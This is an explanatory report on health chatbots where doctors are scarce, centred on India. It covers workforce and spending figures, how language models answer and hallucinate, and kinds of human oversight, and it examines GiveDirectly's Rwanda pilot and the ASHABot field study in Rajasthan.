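# Health chatbots where doctors are scarce: access and human oversight in India and similar health systems

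## Health care in India and the ways chatbots enter it

A health chatbot is any service that lets people ask health questions of a large language model (LLM, or "the model"), a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes answers in ordinary language. Some are general products such as ChatGPT. Charities, hospitals and governments have built others for one purpose, such as pregnancy advice. Where doctors are few or far away, a health chatbot can reach people who would otherwise ask a relative, a shopkeeper or nobody. It can also give wrong advice to people who have no one nearby to correct it. Doctors, charities, governments and technology companies therefore disagree about how widely to offer health chatbots and how much human oversight they need. Human oversight here means any arrangement in which people check, correct, limit or are accountable for the model's output.

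The disagreement matters in practice in India, which has about 1.4 billion people and a public health system that is large on paper but understaffed in many places.

### Who provides care

The lowest tier of public care is the sub-centre, where an auxiliary nurse-midwife (ANM) works. The next is the primary health centre, which should have a doctor, followed by the community health centre, a 30-bed facility that should have a surgeon, a physician, a gynaecologist and a paediatrician. Sub-divisional and district hospitals are above these. In March 2023 India had 169,615 sub-centres, 31,882 primary health centres, 6,359 community health centres and 2,054 sub-divisional and district hospitals, according to OpenGov Asia (2024), which summarised the health ministry's yearly count, *Health Dynamics of India*.

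In a village, the nearest link to this system is usually an ASHA (Accredited Social Health Activist). ASHAs are India's community health workers, local women with three to four weeks of initial training who give basic care and advice and refer patients on. Nearly a million ASHAs each serve about 1,000 people (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, *ASHABot*, 2024). They visit pregnant women, help with check-ups and deliveries, follow newborns, and advise on vaccines and family planning. Officially they are volunteers, and the government pays them by the task. The ANM who supervises them has 18 months of training and a salaried post, but she covers several villages and is often hard to reach. Since the late 2010s, the government has also posted community health officers, a grade between nurse and doctor, at sub-centres. There were more than 139,000 of them by March 2024 (Medical Dialogues, *9,354 Vacant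 Doctor Posts at Rural PHCs, 1,796 at Urban PHCs*, 2024).

Nobody knows exactly how many nurses are working in India. In 2022 the health minister told parliament that the country had 3.34 million registered nursing personnel, which Outlook India's *1.96:1000 Nurse-To-Population Ratio In India At Present* breaks down into 2.34 million nurses and midwives, 944,000 auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs) and a small number of health visitors. Only a little over 200,000 ANMs work in sub-centres and primary health centres, according to the development magazine IDR. The official total had reached 3.94 million by February 2026 and 4.6 million by August, too large an increase to come from six months of new graduates. Only 1.42 million of the 4.6 million appear on the national tracking system, according to SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site that summarises parliamentary data. The Indian Nursing Council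 attributes the gap to jurisdictional problems and resistance from state councils.

Pharmacists and informal providers deliver much of the remaining care. Some pharmacists work in public centres, but most people see one in a shop. Informal providers charge for treatment but have no recognised medical qualification. They are missing from all of these figures because no medical council registers them, although in many villages they are the nearest people who offer paid consultations.

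### What the doctor ratio includes

In July 2026 the health minister, J P Nadda, told the lower house of parliament that India has one doctor for every 778 people. According to NDTV's *Here's What J P Nadda Told Lok Sabha On MBBS Seats*, the ministry counted 1,535,155 registered allopathic doctors (those trained in modern medicine) and 751,768 AYUSH practitioners, and assumed that 80 per cent of both groups were available for work. AYUSH practitioners hold recognised qualifications in Ayurveda, Unani, Siddha or homeopathy and may legally practise within that training, as a minister told the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

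Including them raises the ratio of doctors to people. The government often compares its ratio with a World Health Organization standard of one doctor per 1,000 people, as it did in a February 2026 statement carried by LSW Life Science World's *Update on Health Workforce Availability in Public Health Facilities* (2026). The July figures for allopathic doctors alone, with the same 80 per cent assumption, give a ratio of about one per 1,160, which falls short of that standard.

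The counts behind the ratio are also uncertain. In the February statement, the ratio was 1:811 and the allopathic register held 1,388,185 names. Five months later, the register held 147,000 more. That increase exceeds a full year's intake of medical students, so much of the improvement probably comes from adding existing doctors to the register. The count of AYUSH practitioners has not changed since at least February 2025. The government has started a cleaner National Medical Register, but it had approved only 1,800 doctors by June 2026 (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *Only 1,800 Registered Medical Practitioners approved under government scheme*).

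A national average also does not show where doctors work. In March 2023 there were 40,583 doctors at primary health centres, 26,280 at community health centres and 45,027 at sub-divisional and district hospitals. Together they made up fewer than one in ten registered allopathic doctors. Most of the others work privately or in teaching hospitals, largely in cities and towns.

At the primary level, the public shortage is mainly one of distribution, since there were more doctors than centres. Rural community health centres, however, needed 21,964 specialists and had 4,413, a shortfall of 80 per cent, while urban ones had 56 per cent of the specialists they needed, according to ThePrint. The ministry's next count, with data for March 2024, looks no better in the states whose figures local newspapers have examined. De Sarkar (2026) reported in *Over 80 percent specialist doctor posts vacant in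 Punjab CHCs* that none of Punjab's 84 rural community health centres had all four specialists.

Vacancy figures can understate the shortage of doctors, because a post counts as vacant only if a state has created it. In late 2024, India had 9,354 vacant doctor posts at rural primary health centres and 1,796 at urban ones. In Nagaland, rural primary health centres needed 125 doctors by the national norm, but the state had created 71 posts and filled 65 of them, according to Eastern Mirror. It therefore had six vacancies but was short of 60 doctors. Cities also have too few primary health centres, with 6,528 against a requirement of 9,793, according to The Tribune.

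### What households pay

Households paid 42.7 per cent of all health spending in India themselves in 2023–24, down from 64.2 per cent ten years earlier. The health ministry, quoted in The Hitavada's *India’s health spending TRIPLES to Rs 4.14 lakh cr in ’23-’24* (2026), describes the fall as progress towards a "financially protective" system. The economist Lekha Chakraborty points out that the amount households paid per person still rose, from Rs 2,767 to Rs 2,901 in the latest year. *India’s health financing and benefit incidence* (Chakraborty, 2026) attributes the rise to illness that is more chronic and needs more outpatient care. The increase of about 5 per cent roughly matched the rise in consumer prices, so families paid about as much in real terms as the year before, and their share fell because government spending grew faster.

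What a patient pays depends mostly on whether she goes to a public facility. In a national survey in 2025, the median bill for a hospital stay was Rs 11,285 overall and about Rs 1,100 in public facilities, and the median for a public outpatient visit was zero, according to Business Today (2026). But public facilities handled only 35 per cent of rural outpatient care, up from 28 per cent in 2014, according to NDTV's *Healthcare Access Improves, Out-Of-Pocket Expenditure Declines Across India*. People got the rest of their care elsewhere and usually paid for it. Even a free visit can cost a day's wages. The quality of the care is disputed.

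### How a model produces an answer

A model splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text, then adjust them further to favour answers that score well for helpfulness and accuracy. For a common question, the true answer is usually also the most probable one because thousands of pages contain it. For a rare question, such as one about an Indian brand name, a guideline revised last year or a village word for a symptom, the training text may be thin, but the model still produces a smooth, confident sentence. An answer can be fluent and wrong because the model learns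 grammar from all of its training text but a particular fact from perhaps a handful of pages. Such an invented or false statement is usually called a hallucination. Newer models can search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply, which makes errors rarer but does not rule them out.

Builders of health chatbots often add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in an approved collection and the model answers from them. This cuts down on made-up answers but brings other problems. When Ramjee and colleagues piloted such a system in Hindi, they traced three wrong answers to government-approved documents that disagreed with one another, for example about a dose. In another case, the translation step turned "ASHA" into "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi, and the system found nothing to answer from.

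### Four arrangements

A user asked one of the chatbots that IDR describes, in Hindi, whether taking a calcium tablet in the morning and an iron tablet in the afternoon could cause problems. Pregnant women in India routinely receive both. If one of them asked whether she could take the two together, the standard advice would be to take them some hours apart, because calcium reduces how much iron the body absorbs. A doctor could answer this in half a minute. A wrong answer would do little harm by itself, unless it led her to stop taking one of the tablets. The greater danger is that she is asking because she feels dizzy and breathless, in which case she may be severely anaemic and need a blood test.

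In unaided use, she or a relative types the question into a general chatbot and acts on the reply with no professional involved. A strong current model will very probably answer this question correctly. But it has no access to her blood results, and the dizziness will come up only if she mentions it, either unprompted or in answer to a follow-up question. She can also ask about anything else at any hour, such as her husband's chest pain or a cousin's skin cream.

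A purpose-built health chatbot on WhatsApp, such as the one the Indian maternal health nonprofit ARMMAN runs for pregnant women, covers fewer topics. Its answer about the tablets would rest on material that medical staff had selected, and a question outside its scope would go to a person or get no answer. A narrow scope makes a service easier to check, but it also makes it easier for users to ask something the service can't handle. The Ipas Development Foundation found this with Disha Didi, a mostly menu-based chatbot for adolescent girls that dates from 2021. Girls used so many different words for menstruation that the question bank did not cover them all, and the bot often gave wrong responses. Ipas first had counsellors answer unresolved questions by chat, but the girls were often offline by the time a counsellor joined, so it switched to a helpline open from 7 am to 7 pm.

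The third arrangement puts a community health worker or an ANM between the model and the patient. A woman asks her ASHA a question, and the ASHA types it into her own phone and reads the model's answer. ASHABot, in Rajasthan, works this way, and ARMMAN has a similar tool for ANMs. ARMMAN's two tools together run in 31 districts of Uttar Pradesh, Telangana and Maharashtra. The health worker can see that the woman is pale, ask when she last had a blood test and send her to the health centre. She can also pass on a wrong answer, which the woman may trust more from her than from a phone.

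Finally, a model can be built into a clinician's record system as clinical decision support, which the patient never uses directly. A doctor or nurse enters the visit, and the software comments on the diagnosis or treatment plan while the patient is still in the room. It might flag that the prescription schedules iron and calcium for the same hour or, more usefully, that the haemoglobin result is dangerously low and the plan includes no referral. Because it needs a clinician, a computer and an electronic record, it can improve a woman's care only once she has reached a clinic.

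In general, each of these arrangements involves health professionals more than the one before it and could reach fewer people right away.

### Four kinds of oversight

"Human oversight" covers several quite different jobs, and people who agree that a health chatbot needs it may have different ones in mind.

One job for doctors is approving the content beforehand. For example, they agree on a passage that tells women to take the tablets some hours apart, and the chatbot then draws on it. ARMMAN built its ANM tool on government-approved guidelines and its own training material, and the state health missions reviewed its tools before rollout. Approving content in advance keeps costs down because one approval serves every woman who later asks. Doctors approve the exact words women will read in a menu-based service, but they approve only the source when a language model composes a new sentence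 from it each time.

The most demanding kind of oversight keeps an expert in the loop, with a clinician or supervisor verifying or correcting individual replies. A nurse who read the exchange about the tablets could fix a mistake before it did harm and add the question about dizziness. However, each question takes some of her time, and the woman may have to wait. To save experts' time, developers send them only the questions that the software cannot answer, as ASHABot and ARMMAN's ANM tool do. But if the software gives a confident wrong answer, the question counts as answered and no nurse sees it.

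Auditing a sample of replies afterwards takes less of reviewers' time than checking every one. ARMMAN's medical reviewers read the first 500 queries during its initial rollout in Uttar Pradesh and Telangana, and they now read 5 per cent each month. If the sample is random, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing any one bad reply. They are more likely to catch repeated mistakes. If the bot wrongly told 20 women in a month to take the tablets together, the chance that at least one of those replies landed in the sample would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The reviewers could then correct the source or the instructions for the next month's users, but the 20 women would already have received the wrong advice.

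Legal responsibility determines who must answer for harm caused by a chatbot's advice, and it does not require anyone to read the conversations. Suppose a woman stops taking iron on a chatbot's advice and then bleeds badly in childbirth while anaemic. Among those who could be responsible are the company that made the model, the charity that built the service, the health worker who passed on the advice and the state that approved the service. A clear rule would give whoever is liable a reason to invest in the other three kinds of oversight. India has no settled rule for chatbots. Accountability "remains an evolving area", Amrita Mahale of ARMMAN told IDR.

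The kinds of oversight that are possible depend on how the chatbot is used. A general chatbot has no fixed set of passages for a health ministry to approve, and the company holds the conversation logs, so outsiders can audit only what it lets them see or what they can learn by posing test questions. The law is therefore the main means of controlling unaided use. A purpose-built service can have all four kinds of oversight if someone pays for them. When an ASHA uses the chatbot on a patient's behalf, she can check its answer, but her check is limited because she asked about something she did not know. A clinician is better placed to disagree with the software and is already responsible for the prescriptions she signs.

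### How many people already ask

Reliable counts of Indians who put health questions to chatbots are scarce, and the most striking number in circulation, 231 million Indian ChatGPT users, is a mistake. South First's *India's 'midnight doctor' ChatGPT is getting diagnoses dangerously wrong* (2026) reports that India accounts for 16.5 per cent of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic, just behind the United States, but does not name the source of that measurement. The article then gets 231 million by taking 16.5 per cent of India's population, although the percentage is a share of worldwide traffic. Estimating the number of Indian users would require the number of ChatGPT users worldwide and some idea of how often Indians use it compared with everyone else. The estimate would still include people who use ChatGPT for homework and office letters, so it would also require a figure for the share of health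 questions.

Operators' logs are more reliable because they record actual questions to a health service, but they are small. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* counts 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages, all from the Udaipur area. Those 869 are less than 0.1% of the country's ASHAs.

Unaided use is surely far larger, and the best available guide to its scale is how many people are ill. In the 2025 national survey of 139,732 households, 13.1 per cent of people reported an illness in the previous 15 days, or roughly 185 million people across the population. If one in twenty of them consulted a chatbot, that would be about nine million people a fortnight, not counting anyone who asked on behalf of a child or out of worry. The one in twenty is an assumption, used only to give a sense of scale. A question about chatbots in the next round of the survey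 would replace it with a measured figure.

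## The case for giving everyone access now

Anyone in India with a smartphone and a data connection can already ask a general chatbot about a fever or a prescription. Supporters of open access want to keep it that way. They also want governments and charities to bring chatbots to people who don't yet have them, without waiting for clinicians to supervise the answers. They argue that if a clinician has to approve each answer, a service can help only as many people as its clinicians have time for, and India is short of clinicians where the need is greatest. They also argue that people who are ill this month will ask somebody in the meantime, and may get worse advice than a chatbot would give them.

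### Who makes the case

Most supporters of giving everyone access now have some reservations. The investor Vinod Khosla made the boldest case for it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. "This is not helping a doctor, this is building a doctor," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vinod Khosla* (2026). His AI doctor would talk to patients in any Indian language, diagnose, order tests, prescribe, manage chronic disease and send emergencies to hospital, all at almost no cost. A nonprofit would build it and hand it over to Aadhaar, the national identity system that made India's instant payments network possible. Khosla said he had once looked at how India could match the American ratio of doctors to patients by ordinary means, and had concluded that a trillion dollars and several decades would not be enough.

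He was more cautious about supervision. Doctors would at first approve the AI's dialogue, treating it like a new graduate, though he expected this to become unnecessary within two or three years. This caution is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same speech that, apart from physical examination, there is very little a doctor can do that the AI can't do today. If that claim is right, doctors' approval would mainly help adapt the system to Indian languages and regional diseases, which he said would take many rounds of revision.

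Makani, Agrawal and Agrawal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-powered Healthcare for India* (*National Medical Journal of India*), quote with approval Khosla's earlier slogan, "a free primary care physician for every Indian, available 24/7". They agree that good care can't reach everyone without AI, and they would let it answer basic questions on its own in some settings. But they want it to extend the reach of doctors, not replace them. For families nursing a dying relative at home, they prefer a tool that follows a local script and passes on any question outside it, because these caregivers often can't tell sound advice from advice that is made up, or that is correct but useless where they live. Many people with no doctor nearby have the same difficulty, so the concern applies to much of the group that open access is meant to help.

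The AI Access Initiative, which grew out of the global health charity Evidence Action, makes the narrower claim that there is a potential case for WhatsApp chatbots that do triage, helping people decide how urgently they need care and where to get it. It argues in Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative publishes opportunity analysis on direct-to-consumer health chatbots* that half the world lacks essential health services, and that part of the problem is often "knowing when to seek care". On this view, much of a chatbot's benefit comes from sending people to a clinic sooner.

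OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision in one eye. The mother was in Indonesia, where the family had put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. She has since recovered most of the sight in that eye. Companies pick stories that flatter their products, and this one involved a professional in California who knew what details to enter. Still, the family had not known they needed a blood pressure monitor and a hospital, though they had both within reach.

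OpenAI reaches far more people than any of the others. In January 2026, more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). By July that number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The July announcement was mainly about linking medical records to ChatGPT, which only American users can do. More important for India, free users now had a model that OpenAI rated close to its best on hard health questions.

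OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "supporting, not replacing" professional care and concedes that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital". Its *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of proposals for American policymakers, calls for human practitioners to remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI's policy papers assume that a clinician is involved, but ChatGPT works the same way for a villager in Bihar who has no clinician.

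### The care people get now

Supporters say health chatbots should be compared with the care users would otherwise get, which may be a hurried visit to a public clinic, an injection from an informal provider, or nothing. Critics usually compare chatbots with a good doctor, but supporters reply that users often would not have seen one.

The best evidence on that care comes from simulated patients. Researchers train local people to present one scripted illness in the same way to many providers, who don't know that the patient is an actor. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) sets out how to design such studies in poorer countries. Compared with reading clinic records, this method makes it easier to tell whether the provider got the illness right, because the researchers know what it is supposed to be. It also rules out a difficult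 patient as the reason for a bad result, because every provider sees the same case.

The case for open access depends most on *In urban and rural India, a standardized patient study showed low levels* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2012). In the study, 22 actors made 926 visits to 305 providers in rural Madhya Pradesh and in Delhi. Each actor had 150 hours of training, according to the World Bank's *Shocking facts about primary health care in India, and their implications*. The actors complained of asthma, chest pain that suggested unstable angina, or dysentery in a child who had stayed at home.

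The average visit lasted under four minutes in rural Madhya Pradesh and a little over five in Delhi. In the Madhya Pradesh sample, providers named a diagnosis in about a third of visits, and only about 12 per cent of those diagnoses were correct, or roughly four in every hundred visits. Treatment was correct more often, about 30 per cent of the time. A provider can treat a patient properly without naming the illness, for instance by sending a man with chest pain to hospital.

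Das and colleagues found only small differences between trained and untrained providers in rural Madhya Pradesh in how many of the essential questions and examinations they completed. Two thirds of the sampled providers had no medical qualification. *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2015), a later study in the same state, compared public with private clinics. Most of the private providers lacked formal training, but they spent longer with the actors than public providers did, completed more of the checklist and were as likely to give a correct treatment. The same public doctors tried harder and did better when the researchers sent actors to their private practices. So some of the poor care in public clinics came from low effort rather than lack of knowledge. This helps the case for chatbots, since a model works the same way for the last patient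 of the day as for the first.

These results are old, though. The actors visited the Delhi clinics in 2009, and the government has since posted well over 100,000 community health officers to sub-centres. Researchers have used the method in India more recently, but much of that work concerns tuberculosis. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) combined 3,086 visits from India, China, South Africa and Kenya. Tuberculosis is important in India, but it doesn't represent the whole range of questions people ask a chatbot.

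Madhya Pradesh doesn't represent the whole country either. In a 2022 review, *Informal Providers*, more than 90 per cent of informal providers in the best states, such as Tamil Nadu and Gujarat, correctly diagnosed eclampsia, tuberculosis and dysentery. In Jharkhand, Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, between 5 and 16 per cent did. A chatbot that improved on the usual care in Bihar might therefore add nothing in Tamil Nadu, or make care worse.

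Evidence that existing care is poor doesn't show that a chatbot would be better. The actors had memorized their symptoms and answered whatever the provider asked. A worried mother may leave out a crucial detail, and a chatbot can't listen to her child's chest or hand over rehydration salts. Supporters can cite a comparison in Rwanda, mentioned by Dunhill (2026), in which AI tools outperformed clinicians, but patients need more from a visit than a good written answer. The cleanest test would give ordinary people the same scripted illnesses, have some consult a chatbot and others a local provider, and score what each person ended up doing.

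### GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, has tried something close to open access. In rural Rwanda, it offered recipients of one-time payments of about $1,000 a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT and would discuss any subject. Most charities limit their chatbots to a topic such as farming. GiveDirectly gives cash because it thinks people know best what they need, and it applied the same reasoning to information.

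GiveDirectly's staff expected questions about the cash programme, spending plans and small businesses, and they got many. But recipients soon began asking about their marriages, neighbours and health as well. In an example from GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026), one recipient asked, "Why does my child cough at night?" Another used her new smartphone to ask about pregnancy. GiveDirectly hasn't said what share of the questions concerned health.

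Between November 2025 and April 2026, a group of 832 people sent the chatbot 21,169 messages, or about one per person per week. The count includes photos, voice notes and menu taps, so the number of real questions was lower. It is also unclear how many people ignored the chatbot. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes the 832 as the people who were offered it, but another account from the charity describes them as the people who used it.

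The charity emphasises night-time use, when farm work is done, the children are asleep and every office is closed. Its own hourly data show peaks at about 11 in the morning, 3 in the afternoon and 9 in the evening, so the night was one of several busy periods. OpenAI similarly reports that in the United States seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. But a clinic open during those hours on weekdays is closed for 73 per cent of the week, so questions spread evenly around the clock would give about the same figure. Both sets of numbers show that people use chatbots at hours when no clinic would have answered, but not that they do so because the clinic is shut.

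Nobody has measured whether any of this improved anyone's health. GiveDirectly has so far used focus groups and users' messages to study only whether people can use the chatbot and what they use it for. It is now comparing different instructions to the model. After that it plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it won't expand the service unless the chatbot makes a measurable difference. But the outcomes it intends to measure are economic, so even a successful trial wouldn't show whether the coughing children got better care.

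The pilot was also less open than the word "unrestricted" suggests. When a recipient raised a dangerous topic, such as self-harm or abuse, the chatbot was set to reply only by asking them to phone the charity's call centre. Staff there watched the conversations for warning signs and could contact people themselves. The pilot therefore had human oversight, though not by clinicians. Indian users of the ordinary ChatGPT app have no such call centre.

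People in India would probably ask about similar things, since there is little reason to think that poor families in Bihar would avoid mentioning their children's illnesses to a chatbot that lets them discuss anything. How much they would use it is harder to predict from the Rwandan pilot. Use there may have been higher because the recipients had just received a large sum of money, many had not owned a smartphone before, and a charity they knew had introduced them to the chatbot. But the model's Kinyarwanda was often poor, which may have put people off.

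### Consent and privacy

When GiveDirectly described the pilot on an online forum, a commenter named Nick Laing questioned whether recipients could really consent to having their messages read, given their level of education and the cash on offer. He also asked what would happen if someone wrote about harming themselves, and whether people knew that outsiders might respond to what they wrote. He still thought the idea was worth trying.

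GiveDirectly replied that it obtains consent when recipients enrol and removes names before it analyses the messages. It tells recipients that staff may read their conversations, that using the chatbot is optional, and that refusing has no effect on their payments. Before launch, the charity had tested the kinds of questions Laing raised, and it directs anyone who sends a worrying message to the call centre. It admits that it can't look out for recipients' safety without reading what they write, even though they value the chatbot partly as a private place to think.

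This is a reasonable answer about procedure, but it doesn't show that recipients understood what they had agreed to. GiveDirectly could check this by asking a sample of them some weeks later. A person who has just been promised $1,000 may also doubt that saying no is as harmless as the staff claim.

Supporters also argue that the alternatives aren't private. In a small village, asking a neighbour or the local shopkeeper about a pregnancy or an infection can mean that everyone knows by evening. GiveDirectly believes that recipients confided in the chatbot partly because it was not a person who might judge them. A chatbot protects against being overheard by a neighbour, which is the more immediate fear for many people, but not against the company that runs it. OpenAI promises not to train its models on connected medical records, but that feature is for Americans. For ordinary conversations,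 training depends on a general setting, which the user can change if she knows it exists and can find it. A first-time smartphone user is unlikely to know about it or find it, so open access on these terms gives the weakest privacy to the people it is most meant to help.

### A break-even calculation

Even if most users benefit, some may be worse off. A man with chest pain who lives near a competent doctor might ask a chatbot, feel reassured and stay at home. Whether open access does good overall depends on how many people are harmed in this way and how badly.

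Suppose a share *s* of users give up competent care because of the chatbot, and each of them loses an amount *l*, measured in some unit of health such as days of illness. Everyone else gains *g* on average. The average effect per user is then

(1 − *s*)*g* − *s**l*

which is above zero when *s* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If a typical gain is 1 and a typical loss is 4, the break-even share is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Among 100 users, 80 would gain 1 each and 20 would lose 4 each, and the two totals would cancel out.

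| Gain per user who benefits (*g*) | Loss per user who gives up care (*l*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11% |

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured *s*, *g* or *l* for health chatbots in India. The gain depends on both the quality of an answer and what people do with it. In a trial at Oxford, people who had a model to help them made no better choices than people who did not.

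Where existing care is poor, a decent answer is worth more, so *g* is higher. Few people there have competent care to give up, so *s* can't be large. Both effects favour open access in places like the villages that Das and colleagues studied. The case is weaker in a city with good clinics, where the same chatbot could do harm.

The break-even share of 20 per cent looks too high, because many users will be neither better nor worse off. Some will have asked out of curiosity, and others would have recovered anyway. If that describes half of all users, only the other half can benefit, and the break-even share falls to 10 per cent.

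The other problem is that the losses may be rare and very large, since most people who skip a visit to the doctor come to no harm. An average loss of 4 could mean that one person in 250 loses 1,000 and the rest lose nothing. If one in five users gave up care in a pilot the size of GiveDirectly's, which had 832 users, that would be 166 people, with about an even chance that none of them came to serious harm (0.996¹⁶⁶ ≈ 0.51). If none did, the organisers would see happy users and no injuries, even though the true average effect was zero. Finding such losses takes a much larger trial, or records that link chatbot use to hospital admissions and deaths.

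The formula also compares open access only with having no chatbot, whereas many critics want a supervised service. Suppose one user in ten gives up competent care, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 4. Open access then yields an average benefit of 0.5 per user (0.9 − 0.4). If supervision prevented all the losses and left the gains unchanged, a supervised service would yield 0.9 per user, so it would do more good in total if it reached more than about 56 per cent as many people (0.5 ÷ 0.9). ASHABot, with its 869 health workers, falls far short of that share. But if one user in five gave up competent care, the gains and losses from open access would cancel out, and even a supervised service as small as ASHABot would do more good.

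## The case for keeping a health worker between the model and the patient

Many people who want models widely used in health care would have them advise a health worker instead of the patient. The worker can examine the patient, knows the family and can make a referral to a clinic. PATH, a global health nonprofit based in Seattle, is studying this approach with the Rwanda Biomedical Center, a government agency. In India its main supporters are Khushi Baby, the nonprofit that runs ASHABot in Rajasthan, and Microsoft Research India, which developed the technology behind the chatbot. Local governments have begun to adopt the approach. In March 2026 the health department of Thane district, next to Mumbai, launched an app that helps ASHAs manage home visits and vaccinations and includes an AI chatbot for quick guidance, as Sayyed reported in *Thane District Launches 'ASHA Sparsh' App* (2026).

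### What the worker adds

Mani Devi, an ASHA in rural Rajasthan, noticed that a newborn was not gaining weight. She asked ASHABot what a baby of that age should weigh, and it replied 4 to 5 kilograms, which was more than this baby weighed. When she asked what to do, it advised feeding the baby eight to ten times a day and explained how to tell the mother without alarming her. Microsoft tells the story to show what the bot can do, but it also shows that Devi saw something was wrong, knew to ask about weight, and could return to check. Microsoft does not mention a referral, though a baby who fails to gain weight may need one.

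Supporters argue that a worker like Devi can describe a case properly and may notice when an answer makes no sense for the patient in front of her. She can act on a good answer. She also has a supervisor, so there is someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.

PATH's reasoning begins with the fixed decision tree that community health workers in Rwanda already follow, on paper or in a phone app. It covers common illnesses and may miss unusual ones, whereas a model could take in the whole conversation with the patient. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test this on 800 consultations. Health workers record their visits, software transcribes and translates the recordings, and GPT-4 decides from the text whether to refer the patient. Panels of Rwandan doctors then judge the model's decision and the worker's.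 The workers never see the model's output, so the study can't show whether it would help them treat patients better. Its results would also apply only partly to India, because Rwandan health workers diagnose and treat some illnesses, while ASHAs mostly advise and refer.

Menon and colleagues chose the size of their study using an earlier comparison based on health workers' questions, in which general practitioners were right 73 per cent of the time and the best model 92 per cent. If the gap is close to that large, a worker with a few weeks of training will rarely be able to correct the model's medical advice, and she would be useful mainly for what she can see and do.

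### How ASHABot handles a question

An ASHA sends her question on WhatsApp in Hindi or Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in messages. She can type it, record it or tap one of the bot's suggested follow-up questions. Software transcribes a recording and translates it into English. The model, GPT-4, receives both the Hindi and the English, which helps it handle mistakes. When one ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing (*saans*), the software transcribed her words as "slow mother-in-law" (*saas*). ASHABot inferred the error and answered the question about breathing.

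The software then searches about 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies. The collection began with the government's training module for ASHAs. To find gaps, Khushi Baby gathered 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and the bot could not answer 76 of them. The team added documents on those topics and tested again. When the collection contains an answer, GPT-4 uses it to write a reply in everyday Hindi, which the ASHA receives within seconds as text and a voice note.

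When the collection has no answer, the bot tells the ASHA so. If she asked by voice, it also shows her its transcript so that she can rephrase the question. Meanwhile it asks several ANMs, who can read the question and play the original recording. Once at least three have sent relevant answers, the model picks the most common one. If there is a tie or too few have replied, it asks more ANMs. The ASHA gets the combined answer without the ANMs' names. Doctors on the team approve additions to the collection based on the ANMs' answers, and the bot can then give the same answer to the next ASHA who asks.

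The designers adapted this system from a hospital chatbot for cataract patients, in which an expert checked every answer.

### The field study in Salumbar

Between May and August 2024, Ramjee and colleagues gave ASHABot to 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs in Salumbar district, Rajasthan, for 107 days. A field worker trained them for about 15 minutes and warned the ASHAs that the bot could be wrong. The researchers later interviewed 18 of the ASHAs and 10 of the ANMs, leaving out those who had hardly used it.

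The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, though one woman sent 555 of them and two sent none. Nearly 60 per cent of the messages were taps on suggested questions, and the ASHAs typed only 251. They asked about jaundice in newborns, low blood pressure in pregnancy and why periods stop after a contraceptive injection. They also asked about child marriage and quarrels between husband and wife. Many liked being able to ask simple questions without being scolded, or to raise symptoms they could not mention to a male doctor.

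This privacy can also hide mistakes. At a crowded session, one ASHA gave two babies, a month apart in age, each other's vaccines. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. She said she keeps some questions from ANMs and doctors, so without the bot she might have had no advice. But a supervisor should hear about a vaccination error, and the bot let her settle the matter without telling one.

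ASHAs came to trust ASHABot by asking it questions they already knew the answers to. As it got these right, they checked its other answers less often. They also trusted it more when it replied that it had no answer, because they took this as a sign that it would not make things up. When ASHABot's answer differed from an ANM's, the ASHAs were more inclined to believe ASHABot, partly because its welcome messages named Rajasthan's health ministry as a partner.

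All this weakens the claim that a worker will notice bad answers. In a pilot before the study, field staff marked 9 of 299 answers (3 per cent) as inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the roughly 1,350 answers ASHAs received in Salumbar would have been wrong, or somewhat fewer, since the team had fixed some of the causes. None of the ASHAs described catching one. The only two disagreements with the bot came from the most active user, and Ramjee and colleagues judge that the bot was right both times. In one, it advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should be taken at night after food, her ANM agreed, and she kept to the old advice.

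Some ASHAs held back sensitive questions because they suspected that Khushi Baby was watching. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that a leak would bring trouble to the woman's family. The ASHAs were partly right, because Khushi Baby's staff and the researchers read the questions and answers as a safety measure, although supervisors never saw them. Ramjee and colleagues nevertheless treat such fears as a misunderstanding. Reading the conversations helps protect patients from bad answers, but it can also stop workers from asking sensitive questions.

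The supervisors' part of the system mostly failed. Of the 264 questions the bot could not answer, only 19 got a combined answer from the ANMs. The ANMs each received about four requests a day and accepted roughly one in five overall. A combined answer took more than two days on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found out some other way. Microsoft, however, describes the answers as coming back "within hours".

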